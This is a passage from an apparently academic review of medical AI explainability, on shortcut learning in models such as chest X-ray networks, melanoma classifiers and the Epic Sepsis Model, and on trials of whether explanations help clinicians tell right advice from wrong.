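Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders on medical image models. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal and colleagues applied one to a network for chest X-rays. They had a language model describe each feature using radiologists' reports on the images, then combined the descriptions of the features active in a new X-ray into a report on it. The descriptions are useful for writing reports, but as explanations they depend on the language model's summary of what the images had in common.

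In pathology, Le and colleagues found features whose strength closely followed the number of particular cells in a tissue image, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. Their 2024 paper, *Learning Biologically Relevant Features in a Pathology Foundation Model Using Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that such features also appeared in a separate dataset. Cell counts are a better basis for naming a feature than a glance at the images that activate it most strongly, because anyone can repeat the count. But pathologists already knew about these cells, so the result only confirms that the network represents known biology. The correlation also doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the feature.

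Nakka's *Mammo-SAE* (2025) searched a mammography model for features linked to masses and suspicious calcifications. The strongest features were often active in the areas that experts had marked. The study also found signs that the model relied on confounding factors. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the model's accuracy drops on mammograms where those factors are absent or misleading.

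All three studies used stored images, so they cannot show that naming features improves anyone's care.

Medical language models have been studied less in this way. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had altered a language model's internal activity to trace the cause of an answer, or compared that activity with the reasons the model wrote. Such a study could start from the planted hints. Researchers would look for a feature that becomes active when a question contains a wrong hint, set it to zero, and see whether the model goes back to its original answer. If it did, that would be evidence of what caused the wrong answer, even if the written reasons never mentioned the hint.

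## Does opacity hide errors that testing misses?

The researchers who kept their neural networks out of a pneumonia trial in the 1990s feared that the networks had learned other patterns like the asthma rule and that nobody would notice. Others have since found such errors in several medical models. How they found them matters to reliabilists and their critics, because a hospital can manage without explanations if tests on new patients expose such errors, but good test results are not enough if only explanations do.

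### A pneumonia network that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the lower figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

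Separate results for each institution pointed to the reason. The AUROC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 for NIH patients alone, well below the score for the two groups together. A network can score higher on the combined group than on either group alone if it can tell the two groups apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.861. This ranking is correct for the nearly three-quarters of the pairs compared by the AUROC in which the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH. In about a quarter of the pairs, both patients came from the same institution, so they tie.

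To check that networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues trained more of them on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied the share of these cases that came from each institution.

| Patients with pneumonia, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two institutions | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
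| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave away more about the diagnosis, the networks looked better in the usual kind of test and did worse in Indiana.

Heat maps helped to show how a network could recognise a hospital. The researchers trained another network only to identify where an X-ray was taken, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its maps were often brightest over a metal token that staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty.

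Training a network at a single hospital does not remove the risk either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without a single mistake whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers had to look through the images to discover that the two departments used machines from different makers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

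### COVID-19 networks that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network with similar data. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of images from scientific papers and other online sources, while all the negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

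The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse elsewhere, even though their positive and negative X-rays came from one region.

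The researchers first used saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image.

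Finally, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The predicted odds for the positive X-ray fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is better evidence that the network relies on the markers than the saliency maps are, since Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps can highlight a tag even when a network doesn't use it.

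A network may still use differences between data sources after researchers remove the obvious cues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes COVID-19 networks that did so after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such models should be explained before hospitals use them, mainly because a shortcut can work in more than one place. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test.

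Zech and colleagues give another example. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then do well on stored X-rays from any number of hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no tube yet. A saliency map might suggest this problem, and so might a separate test on patients without tubes, but someone would have to think of the tube before running that test.

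Here, though, an external test did reveal a problem. The main flaw was that the sick and healthy patients came from different places, which a reader could have seen in the dataset's description before anyone trained a network.

### Ink, skin texture and colour

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a purple pen before photographing or removing it. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affected a commercial network for detecting melanoma, using pictures of the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without it. The network correctly classified 84% of the harmless moles without ink but only 46% with it. When the researchers cropped the markings out of the pictures, it correctly classified 97%.

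This experiment did not require access to the network's internals. The researchers suspected the ink and compared pairs of pictures. Heat maps supported their suspicion, but the comparison would have been convincing without them. It also measured the harm, which a heat map cannot do. More than half of the healthy moles with ink would have produced a false alarm.

Such an experiment works only when someone already suspects the cue. In an audit published online in 2023, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee worked with two dermatologists to look for cues nobody had named in advance. They examined five networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. For each one, a generative model altered real photographs until the network's classification changed, while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. The dermatologists then described how the versions differed.

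Some differences were medically sensible, such as darker or more irregular pigment within the mole. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map might have highlighted the surrounding skin without showing what about it mattered, which is the interpretability gap that Ghassemi and coauthors describe. A pair of pictures shows the change, so a dermatologist can judge whether it is related to melanoma.

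The generative model can introduce its own errors. If melanomas in its training data tend to appear on sun-damaged skin, the model may change the skin whenever it changes the mole, even if the network responds only to the mole. To confirm what the dermatologists report, researchers therefore need to alter one feature at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

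### A cue that nobody could locate

Explanations may also miss a cue that a network clearly uses. Judy Gichoya and coauthors reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do by eye. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

The researchers tested possible explanations and found that body-mass index, patients' diseases and breast density each predicted race poorly. The networks could still identify race from images of only part of the body, or from images filtered so heavily that a person could hardly tell they were X-rays. No single region or level of detail accounted for the result.

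The researchers had trained these networks to predict race, so the finding does not show that diagnostic networks use race. But if one did, a radiologist looking at heat maps would probably not notice, and developers would not know what to remove from the images. Comparing the network's error rates between groups would at least show whether it was less accurate for some patients, even if nobody knew which cue it relied on.

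### A priest's visit

A model can also use information that is relevant but comes too late to help. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Deasy and coauthors that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. The developers gave it many variables from hospital records without selecting them first. When researchers examined how it worked, they found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death.

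Families and staff often call a priest when they believe a patient is dying, so the model's predictions partly reflected their judgement. Abgrall and colleagues warn that the model could mislead doctors if the pattern of religious visits changed. Using the visits would have improved its results in tests on past records from the same hospital, but anyone who read a list of its most influential variables could have spotted the problem.

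### The Epic Sepsis Model

Something similar seems to have happened with a model that hundreds of American hospitals used. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

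Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figures, according to the study's key points. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites past research on admitted patients in which only 12% of alerts were correct. At those rates, 1,000 hospitalisations would include 70 cases of sepsis, and the model would catch about 23 of them, miss 47 and raise almost 200 alerts.

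Epic disputed the study. The two sides' results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. A member of the study team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another likely reason. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. In 85% of sepsis hospitalisations, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. An alert after such an order may be correct, but the doctor learns little from it. The researchers therefore calculated the AUROC for 77,582 hospitalisations at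 Michigan in three ways.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was no better than guessing. Part of the drop may have occurred because less data was available early in a hospital stay. But in a news release that Becker's Hospital Review quoted, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' suspicions. An Epic spokesperson told the magazine that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients.

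The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so it was much simpler than the image networks and probably no harder to read than many published risk scores. But Epic kept the formula secret. Had it published the weights, a doctor could have seen how much an order for antibiotics raised the score and asked whether the alert would come too late. Opacity did hide an error here, but publishing the formula would have exposed it without any explanation method.

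Reading the model's weights could not have shown that its AUROC at Michigan would be 0.63, so the tests would still have been needed. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 from external studies. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

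### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each health system can adjust it to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems.

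The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version was more accurate even though its boosted trees are harder to interpret than the original's logistic regression. Outside testing and a better design helped this product more than simplicity had.

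The alerts remain a burden because, at thresholds that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected.

Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model would catch only about 42% of all cases there. They did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

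### How the errors came to light

The table gives each model's result before or without the test that exposed the problem.

| Model | What it relied on | Earlier result | Who found this, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network | Signs of the hospital | AUROC 0.931 | Zech and colleagues, with tests at a new site and separate results by hospital |
| COVID-19 networks | Markers and patient position, among other cues | High on held-back X-rays | DeGrave and colleagues, with an external test, then saliency maps, generated images and swapped markers |
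| Melanoma network | Ink on the skin | Cleared 84% of harmless moles without ink | Winkler and colleagues, with pictures of the same moles with and without ink |
| Five melanoma networks | Skin texture and colour balance, as well as real signs | Varied by network | DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and two dermatologists, with generated images |
| Race-prediction networks | Unknown | AUROC 0.91–0.99 on X-rays | Gichoya and coauthors, by training networks for the purpose |
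| Intensive-care model | A priest's visit | No figure in Abgrall and colleagues | Researchers who inspected its influential variables |
| Epic Sepsis Model, original version | Probably doctors' own orders | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | Michigan researchers, with external validation, then tests by time of treatment |

Testing at a new site showed that the pneumonia, COVID-19 and sepsis models were worse than they had seemed, but not why. For the COVID-19 networks, saliency maps and generated images suggested a cause, which the researchers confirmed by altering the X-rays. For the sepsis model, knowing one of the inputs and the times of doctors' orders was enough to suggest what to test. Inspection probably helped most with the intensive-care model, as it had with the asthma rule.

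These cases can't show how often each method works. Researchers can only publish errors they found, and a network that reads hospital tags makes a more interesting paper than one that passes every test. Errors that are the same everywhere and invisible on a heat map are probably missing from the table. Researchers also built several of the networks themselves, so these may not represent the devices on sale.

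A better study would use a random sample of models in use, including some that nobody suspects of errors. One team would test the models at new hospitals and in smaller groups of patients. A second would use explanations and generated images to look for errors, and a third would read only the list of inputs and the description of the training data. None would see the others' results. For each suspected error, independent researchers would then change the cue the model was thought to rely on, or find patients without it, and check whether the model's accuracy fell. This would also show how many false alarms each method produced.

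The overlap between two teams would give a rough idea of how much both had missed. If one finds n₁ real errors, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total number is about

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 20 errors by testing, another finds 15 using explanations, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, so the teams have found 25 and missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that errors missed by one team are no harder for the other to find than the rest. A cue like the one for race might escape both teams, which would make the estimate too low, so the researchers should also plant some known errors and see how many the teams find.

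DeGrave and colleagues would have a strong case for requiring explanations before a hospital uses a model if explanations revealed many serious, confirmed errors that testing missed. If they revealed only a few, hospitals would do better to spend their money on more tests.

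## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

Some errors will get past every check that developers and hospitals make before they use a model. The clinician who reads the output is then often the only person who can stop an error from reaching a patient. An explanation should help the clinician do this. For example, it should lead the doctor of the woman with pneumonia to disregard the image network's 28% if that figure reflects the portable X-ray machine.

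### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trusting a model more helps clinicians only when its advice is right, though developers often hope that explanations will increase trust. Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, makes this harder. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, describe it as disregarding, or not looking for, information that contradicts the machine's answer. A doctor who sees a model's high estimate for pneumonia and stops looking for signs of heart failure shows automation bias, even if the patient does have pneumonia.

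For a yes-or-no question, a clinician's accuracy when working with a model is

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O,

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, F is the share of right advice that the clinician follows, and O is the share of wrong advice that the clinician overrules. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients, and a doctor follows 90% of its right advice and overrules 50% of its wrong advice. The doctor is right for 82% of patients. An explanation then makes the doctor more trusting in general, so that F rises to 95% and O falls to 40%. Accuracy rises to 84%, although the doctor has become worse at spotting errors. With a model that is right for only 60% of patients, the same change would lower the doctor's accuracy from 74% to 73%.

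A better measure of whether someone can tell right advice from wrong is the gap between how often they follow each. In this example, the doctor at first followed 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. With the explanation, the gap shrank to 35 points.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and coauthors published a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

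The first two cases came without a model's estimates and provided a baseline. The next six came with estimates from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

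At baseline, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how this changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. The Hospitalist reported that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Clinicians were 2.3 percentage points more accurate on the biased cases when they saw heat maps, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse.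 Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been less accurate than they were on their own.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen maps that were obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. But a clinician had to see that the over-80s model's map marked bone, know that thin bone is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was relying on age. Radiologists might have worked this out more often than clinicians who treat patients on hospital wards. The participants were also younger than average for their profession, and in an online survey they couldn't consult a colleague or re-examine a real patient.

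### Radiologists with heat maps

Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw a model's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

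The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that radiologists identified and the share of X-rays without lesions that they cleared. It was 4.7 points higher with heat maps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The table's figure for the share of X-rays cleared is calculated from the two figures above it.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
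| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| X-rays without lesions cleared | 68% | 77% |
| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The whole gain from heat maps came from fewer false alarms, about 10 instead of 14 on the 43 X-rays without lesions. The radiologists did not find more lesions. Reducing false alarms is still a benefit because each one could send a healthy person for a CT scan.

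The heat maps did not help radiologists catch the model's errors, though. Judging from its accuracy figures, the model was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. On average, radiologists overruled 2.9 of these errors without heat maps and 2.5 with them. Five images are too few to show that the maps made radiologists worse at catching errors.

Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the model's advice, both right and wrong. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew only from 30 to 33 percentage points. If the figures in the table held for other models, heat maps would raise the share of X-rays that radiologists read correctly whenever the model was right more than about 42% of the time. Nearly any model a hospital would consider buying is right more often than that, so most of the improvement could come from greater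 trust in a good model.

No radiologists worked without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether either version helped. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists who saw only its score. But it identified just 71% of the X-rays with lesions, which would be a serious weakness if it were used without supervision.

Senoner and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers inspecting pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heat maps helped with both right and wrong advice. Workers with heat maps followed 98.6% of the right advice, compared with 93.5% without them, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong advice, compared with 86.4%. The contrast with radiology probably comes from how easily people can check the highlighted areas. A factory worker can usually see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist may look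 at a highlighted shadow and still not know whether it is a lesion.

### Brain tumours, sepsis and insulin

In a 2024 study by Weina Jin and coauthors, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

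Nagendran and colleagues had nineteen intensive-care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses to study what doctors look at when advice is dangerous. The physicians worked in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. For patients with sepsis, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a dose recommendation with four explanations, and the physicians could change their doses. The recommendation was safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others.

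Their eyes rested on the screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation 94 times on average with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. A physician who knows the usual doses can recognise a dangerous one without reading the reasons for it. An estimate such as the 28% is harder to judge this way because there is no normal range to compare it with.

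The physicians rated the explanations as useful, with an average of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they looked at each. This mismatch calls for caution in interpreting studies of what clinicians prefer. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP, largely because they found its chart intuitive. That finding can help developers design a screen, but it does not show that clinicians who read a SHAP chart will notice a wrong prediction.

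*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases three times, at least a week apart: alone, with a model's recommended dose, and with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The table compares their doses with those of an expert panel.

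| | Alone | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommended dose alone. The clinicians also saw the explanations last, after working on the same cases twice, so practice may account for some of the lower error.

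For ten cases, the researchers shuffled which factor had which effect, making the explanation faulty, and did not warn the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes turned into a loss, particularly for the junior clinicians. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it would record a loss even when a clinician reasonably lost confidence in a dose because the explanation made no sense. A separate score for accuracy would show whether the faulty explanations led to worse doses.

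He and colleagues had also constrained the system's normal explanations to agree with medical knowledge. This makes them more plausible, but may make them less faithful to the model. If the model lowered a dose for a bad reason, the explanation could give a good one instead, and the clinician would have no cause for suspicion.

### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, including the one with radiologists, and made no difference in six, including those by Jabbour and Jin. In the other two, clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of AI help without them.

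The effect on trust was just as mixed. Explanations increased it in four studies, decreased it in three and did not change it in three others. Some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the system explained wrong advice. But in three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, give a more favourable count. Their review of 51 imaging studies reports gains in 23 of 34 studies, but rates only eight papers at low risk of bias. They also count the neurosurgeon study as a gain. The neurosurgeons scored 82.5% on their own and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map, but most of this improvement came from the prediction. Adding the map raised the score only from 87.7% to 88.5%, which is why Jackson and colleagues list the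 same study as showing no effect.

Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations based on similar cases or named concepts were associated with better decisions in several studies. Feature attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. This may be because a named finding gives a clinician something definite to check. But these results come from different studies with different tasks, so they only justify testing the methods side by side.

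*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review, covers 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits. In 22, including some of those 38, results depended on the format, and some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the system.

None of these counts gives an average effect. They give a study of 35 people the same weight as one of 457, and a small study may find no significant effect simply because it has too few participants.

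### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how often the advice was right. The radiologists saw a model that was right on 45 of 50 X-rays, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their results. In Jabbour's study, the model was biased in half of the cases that included one. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased output may have made participants in such a study generally more suspicious, which could explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points even with the standard model. If so, explanations might help less in hospitals where clinicians have seen a model fail.

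Expertise also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which experts and non-experts benefited about equally from AI advice, six in which non-experts benefited more and two in which experts did. Experts tend to trust such advice less, which reduces their benefit when the model is right, but in two studies it also made them less likely to follow wrong advice. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most from good explanations and were harmed the most by faulty ones, so the people who most need help from an explanation may also be the least able to judge it.

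The type of explanation may also matter. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians performed better with local explanations than with global ones, which described the model's design and overall performance. In another, clinicians agreed with the advice more often with local explanations, which is an improvement only if the extra advice they accepted was right. Two studies that compared different kinds of local explanation found no difference in performance.

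### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. The software might hide its estimate until the clinician has entered one, or show it only on request. If the doctor has to record her own estimate of 10% for the woman with pneumonia before seeing the network's 28%, she cannot overlook the disagreement and may go back to the X-ray to find out what she or the network missed.

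Zana Buçinca and coauthors tested several such designs in an online experiment about food choices, published in 2021. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with explanations alone, but rated the most effective designs worst. In medicine, Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared showing clinicians the advice before and after they made their own assessment, and the clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. If a model is usually right, people who have already committed to an answer may be too slow to give it up. The extra step also takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

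Another option is to show how uncertain the model is. An estimate of 28% calls for a different response when the likely range is 26% to 30% than when it is 10% to 50%. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a system that shows its uncertainty as a shape that widens as uncertainty increases. The psychologists valued this because it matched the ambiguity of their own decisions. They were willing to rely on the system only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evidence of its performance.

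Jackson and colleagues found two experiments on showing clinicians how certain a system is. In one, this improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. An uncertainty display works best for cases unlike those in the training data, provided the model can detect that they are unusual. It would have helped little with the pneumonia model for the over-80s, which could give a wrong answer with high certainty because the patient was plainly old.

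The wording of advice may also matter. One study in the same review found that clinicians agreed more often with instructions than with neutral descriptions of what the system had detected. A hospital worried about automation bias could therefore have a model report "signs of fluid at the left base" and leave the decision to admit the patient to the doctor. Nobody in the 45 studies told clinicians afterwards how often they had been right to follow or overrule the model. That seems a serious omission, because people can hardly learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong.

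### Testing explanations in real care

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical care, and only one followed clinicians over time. In 12 of the 45, the researchers made up the AI's advice. Strong and colleagues likewise found that most studies measured short-term performance on a task, and few measured what happened to patients.

Automation bias may be less of a problem on a ward than in an online survey. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. Doctors who are responsible for a patient and know more than the record contains may be harder to sway. But they are also busier and more often interrupted than survey respondents, which could make them check the advice less.

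To settle the question in a trial, researchers would randomly assign clinicians at several hospitals to work without the model, with its output alone, or with its output and an explanation. Comparing the last two groups would show what the explanation adds, and comparing them with the first would show whether the model is worth using. Experts who did not know which group a patient's clinician was in would later judge from the full record whether the model had been right. The researchers would report how often clinicians followed right advice and overruled wrong advice, as well as deaths, complications and unnecessary treatment.

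Researchers would also need to know what clinicians thought before they saw the advice. A doctor who agrees with the model may have reached the same conclusion independently, in which case the advice changed nothing. But asking for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, so researchers should ask for one in a random half of the cases and compare the two halves.

Such a trial would have to be large because a good model makes few errors. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that an explanation raises the share of wrong advice overruled from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group. If the model is wrong for one patient in ten, that means 3,900 patients per group, or 11,700 across three groups. The number needed would be higher still, since decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

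Even a trial of that size might include few of the rare errors that do the most harm, and researchers cannot ethically plant errors in advice about real patients. The same clinicians could face planted errors in simulated consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a suitable method. Physicians question a computer-simulated patient aloud, with or without a diagnostic assistant, and researchers then look for diagnoses that match the assistant's wrong suggestions. Adding a group that also sees the assistant's reasons would show whether those reasons help physicians reject a wrong suggestion or persuade them to accept it.

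## What changes when the decision concerns a population

A clinician who doubts a model's output can examine the patient. When health agencies use models to decide where to send vaccines, when to warn hospitals about flu, or who gets a place in a care programme, often nobody examines each case. For example, software might rank 50,000 people overnight, and staff then telephone the top 1,500.

Errors in such a system are hard to notice. People who belong in the top 1,500 but rank lower get no call and may never learn that a model ranked them, while staff see only the people on the list. An error may show up only in the totals, for example if one ethnic group gets far fewer places than its rate of illness would suggest.

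The official in charge must also answer to the public. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, discuss Broadbent's earlier view that a democracy must be able to justify its policies with reasons that at least experts can follow. An opaque forecast leaves a gap in those reasons, but they don't think the gap always matters. Like reliabilists, they suggest that a long record of correct predictions might justify relying on an opaque model. This approach has an advantage in population decisions when results arrive quickly, as with flu forecasts, which officials can compare with the actual figures within weeks.

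### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from internet searches, what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but with a delay of about two weeks.

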